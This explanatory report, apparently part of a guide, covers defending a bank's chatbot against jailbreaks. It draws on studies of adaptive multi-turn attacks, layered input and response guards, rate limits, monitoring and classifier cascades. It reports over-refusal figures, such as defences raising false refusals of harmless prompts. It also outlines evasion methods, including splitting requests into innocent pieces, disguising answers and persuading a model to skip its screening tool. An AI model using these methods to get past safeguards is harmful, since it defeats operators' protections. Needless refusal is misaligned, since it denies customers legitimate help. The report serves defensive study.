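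An operator might still prefer to keep the prompt's wording private, since knowing the rules can help someone plan another attack. But a strict secrecy rule can make a chatbot refuse innocent questions about what it does. Wallace and colleagues found that the model they trained became worse at answering harmless questions about its system message. A customer who asks whether the chatbot can freeze a card should get an answer. The bank can tell the model not to recite its instructions but should write them on the assumption that customers will eventually read them. A rule against recommending funds would not embarrass the bank if it became public. The amount at which the bank starts checking a transfer for fraud would be useful to a thief, so it belongs in the payment system rather than the prompt.

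## What happens when the same user keeps trying?

A customer whose request the bank's chatbot refuses can reword it and send it again. Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini, and most of their successes came from such repeated attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how well defences that need no retraining withstand this persistence.

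### Ten attempts instead of one

The researchers tested two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of things a model should refuse to do. In the static test, they sent each model one fixed prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, acted as the attacker. It wrote a prompt from a description of the behaviour and revised it after each reply, making up to ten attempts. A separate classifier judged every reply in both tests, and a behaviour counted as achieved if any attempt succeeded.

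They ran both tests with no defence and with three defences: a self-reminder placed after the user's message, spotlighting that marks the whole message as data, and a layered design that combines these two with a response check. In the response check, the same model rereads its answer without seeing the conversation. If it judges the answer harmful, the software sends a refusal instead.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, up to ten attempts |
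|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered design had the lowest attack success rate in every column, but on Qwen the attacker still succeeded on nearly half the behaviours. On Llama, the layered design's lead over the self-reminder after ten attempts was small enough to be due to chance.

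An operator who relied on the fixed prompts could also have chosen the wrong defence for Llama. The self-reminder and spotlighting looked about equally good on those prompts, at 8.0% and 7.0%, but with ten attempts the attacker succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data more easily than out of a plain safety obligation. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the two defences did about equally well on Qwen. The self-reminder also made Llama more cautious in general, refusing 22.8% of a set of safe prompts, compared with 13.6% with spotlighting.

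Those safe prompts come from XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. The layered design raised false refusals on them from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The bank's customers would see lower false-refusal rates, because few of them phrase questions in ways that sound dangerous. Refusals of 200 similar but harmful prompts hardly changed, so most of the added refusals were of harmless prompts.

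The response check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, yet it provided much of the protection. On Qwen's fixed prompts, the two input defences together let 18.3% of attacks through, and adding the check reduced this to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore think a combination with fewer false refusals is possible. The check depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own answers, which may explain why the design held up so much better on Llama.

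### The first design, which protected only suspicious messages

Bayoumi and colleagues originally tried to spare honest users by applying paraphrasing and spotlighting only to messages that a classifier flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, so the model received them with no added defence. Those 116 prompts accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on this design.

The classifier cleared only 39% of the prompts, but a cleared prompt was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. The researchers removed the classifier and applied the defences to every message.

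The bank would make the same mistake with its harm screen if it varied its system prompt with the apparent risk of each message, as Wong and colleagues do. An attack that the screen missed would then also get the mildest instructions. The bank should therefore keep its hardened system prompt for everyone and use a suspicious score only to add restrictions.

### Learning from refusals, or just trying again

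An attacker who keeps trying might eventually succeed by learning from the replies, or simply by having more chances. To separate these effects, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 of the behaviours but hid the replies, telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Attack on 100 behaviours | No defence | Layered design |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 succeeded | 11 succeeded |
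| Up to ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 succeeded | 41 succeeded |
| Up to ten attempts, replies visible | 72 succeeded | 48 succeeded |

Most of the increase remained when the attacker couldn't read the replies. The differences of two and seven behaviours between the last two rows were not statistically significant. In all eight combinations of model and defence in the main experiment, the attacker's first attempt came within seven percentage points of the fixed-prompt result. The rest of the rise came from later attempts.

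This suggests that the bank would gain little by making its refusals vaguer. However, a sample of 100 could miss a modest benefit from reading the replies, and a person or a more capable model might make better use of a refusal than Mistral-7B, which is a small model.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for independent attempts, with the same chance of success for every request, turns the fixed-prompt result into a prediction for ten attempts. For the layered design on Qwen,

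1 − (1 − 0.097)^10 ≈ 64%

The measured rate was 45%. The formula also overestimates the rate for the other seven combinations. It predicts 98% for Qwen with no defence, where the attacker achieved 74.3%, and 34% for the layered design on Llama, where the attacker achieved 11.7%.

The most likely explanation is that some requests stay hard however often the attacker tries. If half of the requests could never succeed and each attempt at the others had a 19.4% chance, one attempt per request would succeed 9.7% of the time. Ten attempts per request would succeed on only 44% of requests, close to the measured figure.

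A repeat of the experiment supports this explanation. Bayoumi and colleagues ran the attack on the 100 behaviours a second time and got the same totals, 72 successes with no defence and 48 with the layered design. About a quarter of the behaviours switched between success and failure. If the attack had the same 48% chance of success on every behaviour against the layered design, about half would have switched. Some requests were evidently harder than others, though chance still affected many of the results.

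The comparison is rough because the 9.7% comes from HarmBench's own prompts, while the attacker wrote new ones. The attacker's chance of success on a first attempt could have been several points higher or lower, which makes a large difference over ten attempts. The attempts also weren't independent, since the attacker could see its earlier prompts and change its approach.

The same formula gives an idea of what a limit would do. If the bank stopped a user after three attempts, the attack success rate would be

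1 − (1 − 0.097)^3 ≈ 26%

With the half-and-half assumption, it would be 24%. Either way, a limit of three would prevent a large share of the successes an attacker gets from ten attempts, provided the bank recognises the failed attempts and can tell that they come from the same person.

### Persistence against commercial models

Bayoumi and colleagues tested models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. Operators who rent a model usually get a much larger one with more safety training. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 such models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the group. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could adapt during the conversation.

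| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which has a commercial interest in these results. Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and it sells a product for this purpose, AI Defense, which it says the findings inform.

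The rates rose for most models but fell sharply for all three of Amazon's. Extra attempts at the same goal can't lower an attacker's chance of achieving it, so the extra turns alone can't explain the drop. The two tests also used different sets of attacks, and the multi-turn set was apparently easier for Amazon's models to resist. The ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 may also be partly due to the different attacks. Conley and Chang count individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked was probably higher than the figures in the table.

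Cisco's team deliberately included difficult prompts and tested the models without an operator's system prompt or filters, so the figures don't predict how often the bank's own chatbot would fail. But the models rank very differently in the two columns, which gives the bank a good reason to test a model with whole conversations before choosing one. The bank should also test the exact configuration it plans to use, because turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

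### Judging the conversation

A screen that is given the whole conversation could detect repeated rewordings and requests split across messages, but the evidence suggests this helps only if the screen can use the extra text.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 98,626 conversations. A small language model converts each message into a vector. A second network then compares the vectors in order and can look back at particular words in any message. This lets the detector catch a gradual escalation without the computation needed to compare every word in the conversation with every other.

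On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, which saw only the last four messages, caught 36.2%. Llama did little better when Hu and colleagues had it check each full conversation for the user's intent, potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. It caught 37.0% when two of the three checks had to be positive and 47.1% when one was enough.

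Training on the relationships between messages seems to have mattered more. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with an average of the message vectors, the detector's catch rate fell to 75.6%. The researchers, who all work for the security company Zscaler, tested the detector on many of the same types of attack it had learned from, although they removed duplicates. The general models had no comparable preparation, so the detector's lead might shrink against unfamiliar attacks.

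Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, found that extra context can make a guard worse. They set each guard's threshold so that it would wrongly end 5% of harmless conversations, and let it read the main model's replies. Attacks written by a Gemini model succeeded 22.6% of the time when Llama Guard 3-1B judged each exchange alone, and 60.6% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. The success rate for attacks written by people fell only from 40.7% to 37.2%. An operator should therefore test its screen on its own conversations, with and without the earlier exchanges, before sending it a longer history.

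Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to choose the threshold. Their system updates a score after every exchange and ends the conversation when the score indicates too much risk. To set the limit, the operator collects n malicious conversations and decides what share γ of future attacks the system should stop in time. It then picks the least strict threshold that stops at least this share of the sample in time:

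((n + 1) / n) × γ

With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 91.5% of them, which means 55 of the 60. The system will then have at least a 90% chance of stopping the next attack in time, as long as that attack comes from the same mix as the sample.

New attack methods break this condition. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the system still met its target in most but not all cases. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that ends every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

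Attacks written by people were also harder to stop than those written by a model. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the detector had to decide before the main model replied, and it again wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations. Their best version failed to stop 11.1% of the Gemini-written attacks by the first malicious message, compared with 61.6% of those written by people. The main model might still have refused some of these messages. Even so, a detector shown to work only on machine-written attacks may do much worse against the bank's actual attackers.

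### Warnings, throttling and bans

A customer can start a new conversation, so the bank also needs to track the account. If a user keeps triggering the same kind of refusal, Anthropic suggests warning them that they are violating the operator's policies before throttling or banning them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also suggests measures such as requiring people to sign up, storing an identifier with each call to the model and having staff review users with high violation rates.

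Throttling can help even if it never blocks anyone permanently. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, attacking one behaviour took about four minutes. If the bank allowed three refused messages a day, an attacker who needed ten attempts would need four days. The bank's staff would have time to notice the pattern, and an impatient attacker might give up.

A milder option is to make the checks stricter for users who have already caused trouble. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may do this to users who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the stricter filters after a period with few or no violations. This makes sense for the bank too. Only 0.5% of its messages are attacks, but the share is presumably much higher among customers with several recent blocks, so a stricter threshold for them would inconvenience fewer honest people for each attack it stops.

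The bank has to set its limits with false refusals in mind. Suppose an honest customer sends 20 messages a month and the bank suspends anyone with three blocked messages in that time. If the bank wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages at random, it would suspend about one in 1,000 such customers each month. At 10%, it would suspend almost one in three. But false refusals aren't random. A fraud victim who keeps describing the crime could reach the limit in a single conversation, so a member of staff should look at the messages before the bank bans anyone.

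A user who keeps trying can also put the operator's own access at risk. On models such as GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access after suspicious cybersecurity activity. If the operator sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the entire organisation may lose access. OpenAI recommends hashing the identifiers so that they don't reveal names or email addresses.

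All these measures weaken when new accounts are free. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company's blocks work only if a blocked user can't open another account. Someone with four accounts and three attempts on each has 12 attempts. For the layered design on Qwen, the formula for independent attempts gives that person a 71% chance of success, compared with 26% for someone with a single account.

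A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account, so losing the account is a serious penalty. For users who aren't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, but this identifies a visit rather than a person. A shop with a public chatbot could require a login for anything valuable and let anonymous visitors ask only simple questions. Anthropic's guidance gives no figures for how much warnings, throttling or bans reduce misuse, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning like this.

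### Monitoring and rapid updates

Counting refusals finds only the attempts that failed. When an attack works, the bank's screen has missed it and the log shows an ordinary-looking answer. Anthropic advises operators to analyse outputs regularly for signs of successful attacks and to use what they find to improve their prompts and filters.

Because no user is waiting for the result, this analysis can use a stronger, slower and more expensive model than the live screen does. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such offline monitoring as part of its protection against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks that work across this whole field, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for them.

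Monitoring is most useful when an attack takes a long time, because the operator has more chances to notice it. Anthropic invited the public to get past an earlier set of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four managed all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. But the classifiers in the challenge were larger than those Anthropic later deployed and were allowed more false positives, so the deployed system may be easier to beat.

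The operator can update its filters once it knows about an attack. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It split them by date, had language models write variations on the older half and trained a classifier on the results. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

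This is strong evidence that a quick update can stop close variants of a known attack. It is weaker evidence that an update can stop new methods, because both halves came from the same testing programme. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around such updates entirely and to require different defences, which could take weeks or months to develop.

Writing variations is probably an important part of repeated attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues replayed each attack that had beaten a defended Qwen once against Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. Successful wording can be quite specific to one model, so a bank that only adds published attacks to a phrase list may block few of the attacks that would work on its own chatbot. The bank's own logs are a better source. It could give its screening model examples from them, which is easier than training a classifier, but it would have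 to measure the effect itself.

Each update can also block more legitimate messages. In Anthropic's test, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If the bank updates its screen after someone obtains an investment tip, the new version might start blocking customers who only ask what an index fund is. The bank should run every update on a saved set of ordinary questions before releasing it.

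## How do the layers combine?

Suppose the bank tests two layers on the same 200 attacks. Its harm screen misses 40 (20%), and a small trained detector misses 100 (50%). An attack reaches the main model only if both layers miss it, so the combined miss rate depends on how many of the screen's 40 misses the detector catches.

If the layers fail independently, the detector misses half of those 40, just as it misses half of all attacks, and the two rates multiply:

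0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

The bank would then have halved the number of attacks that get through. But the detector might miss the same 40 messages, so that 20% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. Or it might catch all 40. The separate miss rates are the same in all three cases, so the bank has to run both layers on the same messages to find out which case applies.

A second layer can also add false alarms, because an honest customer gets an answer only if both layers allow the message. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 2% of legitimate messages and the detector 3%.

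| How the errors overlap | Attacks that get past both layers | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 20% | 3% |
| Independently | 10% | 4.9% |
| Not at all | 0% | 5% |

A new layer may stop more attacks, but it cannot reduce the number of honest customers the existing layers block.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers everything between these extremes. If the layers miss shares p and q of the attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

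share that gets past both = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For the bank this comes to 0.10 + 0.20ρ. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero. A modest correlation of 0.2 would let 14% through. If the misses overlap completely, ρ is 0.5, the highest value possible with these two miss rates.

### Do real layers fail independently?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 deserved blocking. One layer used 174 rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

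| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models shared almost five times as many misses as they would if their errors were independent. Both were Claude models, but pairing models from different companies helped little. Some actions are probably hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on how one measures difficulty.

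A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that a set of three language models had missed. The bank should therefore judge a new layer by how many attacks it catches that the existing layers miss.

The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from an area they weren't written for. Yang found no clear link between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but couldn't prove statistically that they were independent. The study used agent actions instead of customers' messages, and nobody rewrote an action after a layer had blocked it. A person who knows the rules can avoid them on purpose, which is a good reason not to treat the product of the bank's miss rates as a guarantee.

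Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with little safety training, against an adaptive automated attacker with knowledge of each defence and 100 harmful goals. A guard model provided nearly all the protection. On its own, it cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. All seven layers together cut it to 2%, too small a difference to mean anything.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model and attacked the other six layers together. The attacker had beaten every one of the six on 47% of goals when it faced them one at a time, but it succeeded on 57% when it faced them all at once. The strongest of the six had allowed 65% on its own, so stacking the layers helped, but less than half as much as the separate results suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone. Several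 layers blocked almost nothing this attacker wrote, so they could add little protection.

False refusals were also worse than the separate results suggested. When the researchers tested each of the seven layers alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Some layers change what the main model reads instead of just blocking messages, and those changes can affect one another. The harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, so an ordinary application would refuse far fewer. Still, the bank can't predict how its finished chatbot will behave by testing each layer separately.

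The share of attacks that got past the guard model also rose, from 3% to 19%, when the researchers switched to a different attack method that used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

### Nineteen attacks against fifteen defences

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares combinations more broadly. Jiale Luo and Eric Han of the National University of Singapore tested 19 published attacks and 15 defences under the same assumptions. The attacker is the user, who can only send text and read replies. Each attempt is a single message with no prior conversation, and the attacker gets 5 to 80 attempts per goal, depending on the type of attack.

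Luo and Han first ran all the attacks on six undefended models and kept five that were effective and worked in different ways. They then ranked the defences by how well the protected models still answered ordinary questions, and dropped the lowest-ranked. They tested the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easily broken by these attacks. Finally, they combined the best defences from different stages.

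For each attack, the researchers calculated

(success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without the defence

and averaged the results. A defence that cuts one attack from 90% to 9% and another from 10% to 1% therefore scores 90%. To measure usefulness, a language model compared the protected model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, and the researchers recorded how much the share of wins changed.

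| Where it acts | Defence | Average reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Input | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Input | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and WildGuard | 94.2% | −9.9% |
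| Prompt | Ten example refusals | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Prompt | Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Prompt | Example refusals and self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Answer | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Answer | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Answer | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |

Additions to the prompt helped least, though their effect depended on the model. Example refusals and a self-reminder together cut one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 100% to 22% but left it at 100% on Vicuna. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a prompt can only reinforce what a model has learned in training.

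Prompt Guard 2 left 46.0% of attack success in place, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b left 29.9%. If their misses were independent, the two together would leave 13.8%, a reduction of about 86%. Luo and Han measured a reduction of 82.3%, so this rough comparison suggests that the two layers share a few misses.

But the averages combine very different results for different attacks. Prompt Guard 2 stopped two of the five attacks completely and had no effect on another. Multiplying separately for each attack and then averaging gives a predicted reduction of about 80%, so by this method the pair did slightly better than independent layers would. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions, and the comparison is only indicative.

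Together, the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 also beat the rough estimate, with a measured reduction of 69.6% against an expected 63%. The filter nearly eliminated an attack that relies on machine-generated strings, most of which got past Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 stopped two attacks that the filter missed entirely. A layer with a poor average can therefore be worth adding if it stops specific attacks that the other layers miss.

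Luo and Han recommend three combinations for operators with different priorities. They tested these on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful goals, most of which hadn't appeared in the earlier tests. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each combination blocked.

| Priority | Layers | Reduction, older models | Reduction, GPT-5.4-mini | Reduction, Gemini | Harmless prompts blocked |
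|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the input, a self-reminder, three guards on the answer | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the input, two guards on the answer | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

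The combination of layers chosen for security added about two seconds to a small model's average reply. The one chosen for usefulness added about half a second, and the one chosen for low memory use added no noticeable delay.

On GPT-5.4-mini, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of goals against the combination for usefulness, but one attack still succeeded on 21.5% against the combination for low memory use. On Gemini, the same attack succeeded on 57% of goals against the low-memory combination. The two combinations' average reductions in attack success on GPT-5.4-mini are still close, at 92.3% and 90.4%, because the formula counts a fall from 2% to 0.5% as a reduction of only 75%, even though hardly any attacks still succeed. An operator should therefore look at the worst remaining attack as well as the average.

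These results support layering, but they don't show how well it holds up against an attacker who studies the defence. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on undefended models and excluded attacks that build up over a conversation. They didn't fully test the most capable commercial models, because almost no attacks succeeded against them in trial runs. They also didn't test a general model with a short yes/no prompt, like Anthropic's harm screen. The data also show signs of noise. For one attack, adding guards on the answer raised the number of achieved goals from zero to three out of 100, even though a layer that can only block shouldn't raise it.

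McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a pipeline that completely stopped a strong existing attack, but an attack designed against the whole pipeline succeeded in 71% of cases.

### What a response check adds

A second input layer checks the same message as the first, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. A response check examines the main model's answer instead. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what it means, and the answer often makes explicit what the customer's message concealed. This probably helps explain why Haiku 4.5 caught far more harmful answers than harmful requests in CeSIA's tests.

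Two of the attacks in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* show the difference. One uses another language model to reword and disguise the request, and the other puts the request inside a longer, harmless-looking task. The table gives the share of goals each attack achieved on GPT-3.5.

| Checks in place | Reworded requests | Requests within a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| Two guards on the input | 50% | 21% |
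| Two guards on the answer | 9% | 55% |
| All four guards | 4% | 16% |

The input guards did better against requests within a longer task, and the answer guards did much better against reworded requests. An operator with only one kind of guard would have been badly exposed to one of the attacks. But on Vicuna, adding answer guards to the input guards gave no further protection against requests within a longer task.

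A response check can also enforce rules when nobody is attacking. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot for a complete savings plan, the screen should let the request through, but the main model may break the bank's rules by naming a particular fund. The bank can catch this only by checking the answer. Both the screen and the response check must be given the bank's rules.

A separate model is probably better for the check than the main model. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, the main model reread its own answers. This helped a good deal, but it meant that one model's misjudgement could affect both steps.

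For some rules, ordinary code is enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a system prompt and gave an automated attacker ten attempts per round, for up to 500 rounds, to extract them. They tested security rules in the prompt, filters on the input, delimiters, a stated ranking of instructions, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt. The attacker had defeated all of these by round 277. A short test would have missed much of this, because the attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in a single round.

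The researchers also tried a few lines of code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. With this filter in place, alone or alongside the other defences, 15,000 attacks produced no leaks. When they removed it from the full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret, so the other layers were still limiting the damage.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when an answer contained a secret, the chatbot's persona name or a run of at least seven words from the prompt. The filter checks for nearly the same things, so an answer that conveyed a secret in another form would have escaped both the filter and the count. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The result is still useful for text with a fixed form. The bank could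 use the same kind of filter to block any answer containing an internal access key, whatever the customer argued. It couldn't write a comparable filter for investment advice, which has no fixed wording.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The best-documented system that checks both requests and answers comes from Anthropic, a model provider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which had a separate classifier for each. The system's "constitution" is a list of principles that define which content is allowed. Anthropic used Claude to turn these principles into many example requests and answers, translated some into other languages, and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained the classifiers on the results.

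In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations sampled. People did better than the automated attacks in the public challenge, where one of the four participants who completed all eight questions found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across nearly all questions in a field. Anthropic advised using other defences alongside the classifiers.

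*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two general weaknesses in checking requests and answers separately. An attacker can split harmful material into pieces that each look innocent and have the main model reassemble them, so the request classifier misses it. An attacker can also get the main model to disguise its answer in a way that makes sense only to someone who has read the request, so the answer classifier misses it. These attacks often make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, two of the attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The loss varied enough that the researchers expect attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

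One remedy for disguised wording is a classifier that reads both the request and the answer. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer together with the request, in short batches as the main model writes it. A substituted word that looks harmless in the answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that explains it.

This protection took a lot of compute, so the team then built a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides what to do with them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

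Unlike two independent blocking layers, either of which can block a message, a cascade blocks a message only if both stages flag it. If the bank arranged its two layers this way and they failed independently, it would catch only 40% of attacks (0.80 × 0.50), but its false alarm rate would fall to 0.06% (0.02 × 0.03). The first stage therefore has to flag messages much more readily than an ordinary filter, because no later stage can catch an attack it misses. Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage.

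The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity as it processes the conversation. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the main model has already done the calculations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

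The probe's and the classifier's errors were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. This resembles Yang's result for rules and language models, and again suggests that layers should work by different methods.

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

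| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Some rows record only one or two vulnerabilities, so chance could account for the differences between them. The questions and the payments also changed between rounds of testing. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated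 tools and substantial effort. The paid testers had found none that could answer every question in full detail, so a clean result from such a programme doesn't rule out success by more skilled attackers.

During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. By the paper's definition, the figure includes any harmful requests that the system flagged correctly, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries.

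The bank can't expect such figures from a harm screen built with a short prompt. Anthropic trained its classifiers on many examples covering a few grave, fairly well-defined harms, and chose their thresholds carefully. A bank that rents its main model usually can't read the model's internal activity either, so it can't build the probe. But it can give its response check the customer's question along with the answer. It could also send messages that a cheap screen flags as doubtful to a stronger model, if the cheap screen rarely lets an attack through.

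### Who runs the screen?

Layers also depend on whatever decides when to use them. Anthropic's guidance for operators ends with an example that chains several safeguards for AcmeFinBot, an invented financial adviser. The system prompt contains the bot's duties and instructions for the main model to screen the user's query with a tool called `harmlessness_screen`, which returns true or false. The model should then process the query if it complies with the rules and otherwise reply with a fixed refusal.

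With the basic harm screen, the operator's code checks every message before the main model reads it, whereas AcmeFinBot's main model reads the message first and then has to follow an instruction to call the tool. A hostile customer might therefore persuade the main model to skip the screen or disregard the verdict. The main model also writes the text it sends to the tool, so it could shorten or reword the query and leave out the harmful part.

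| | The main model calls the screen | The operator's code calls the screen |
|---|---|---|
| What the main model reads | Every message, before the check | Only messages that pass |
| What the screen reads | The main model's version of the query | The customer's exact words |
| If the verdict is harmful | The main model should refuse | The code sends the refusal |
| If nothing calls the screen | The conversation simply continues | This can't happen unless the code is faulty |

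The AcmeFinBot design is a hardened system prompt with a screening tool attached, so the screen works only if the main model follows the prompt. Anthropic gives no test results for the design. Letting the main model call a screen can still help, because the model has the conversation in context and can request a check at a point that fixed code wouldn't anticipate, such as when a customer's third question changes the meaning of the first two. The bank could offer the tool for such cases and still have its code screen every message. Deep and colleagues similarly recommend enforcing security limits in application code, based on their experiments with secrets.

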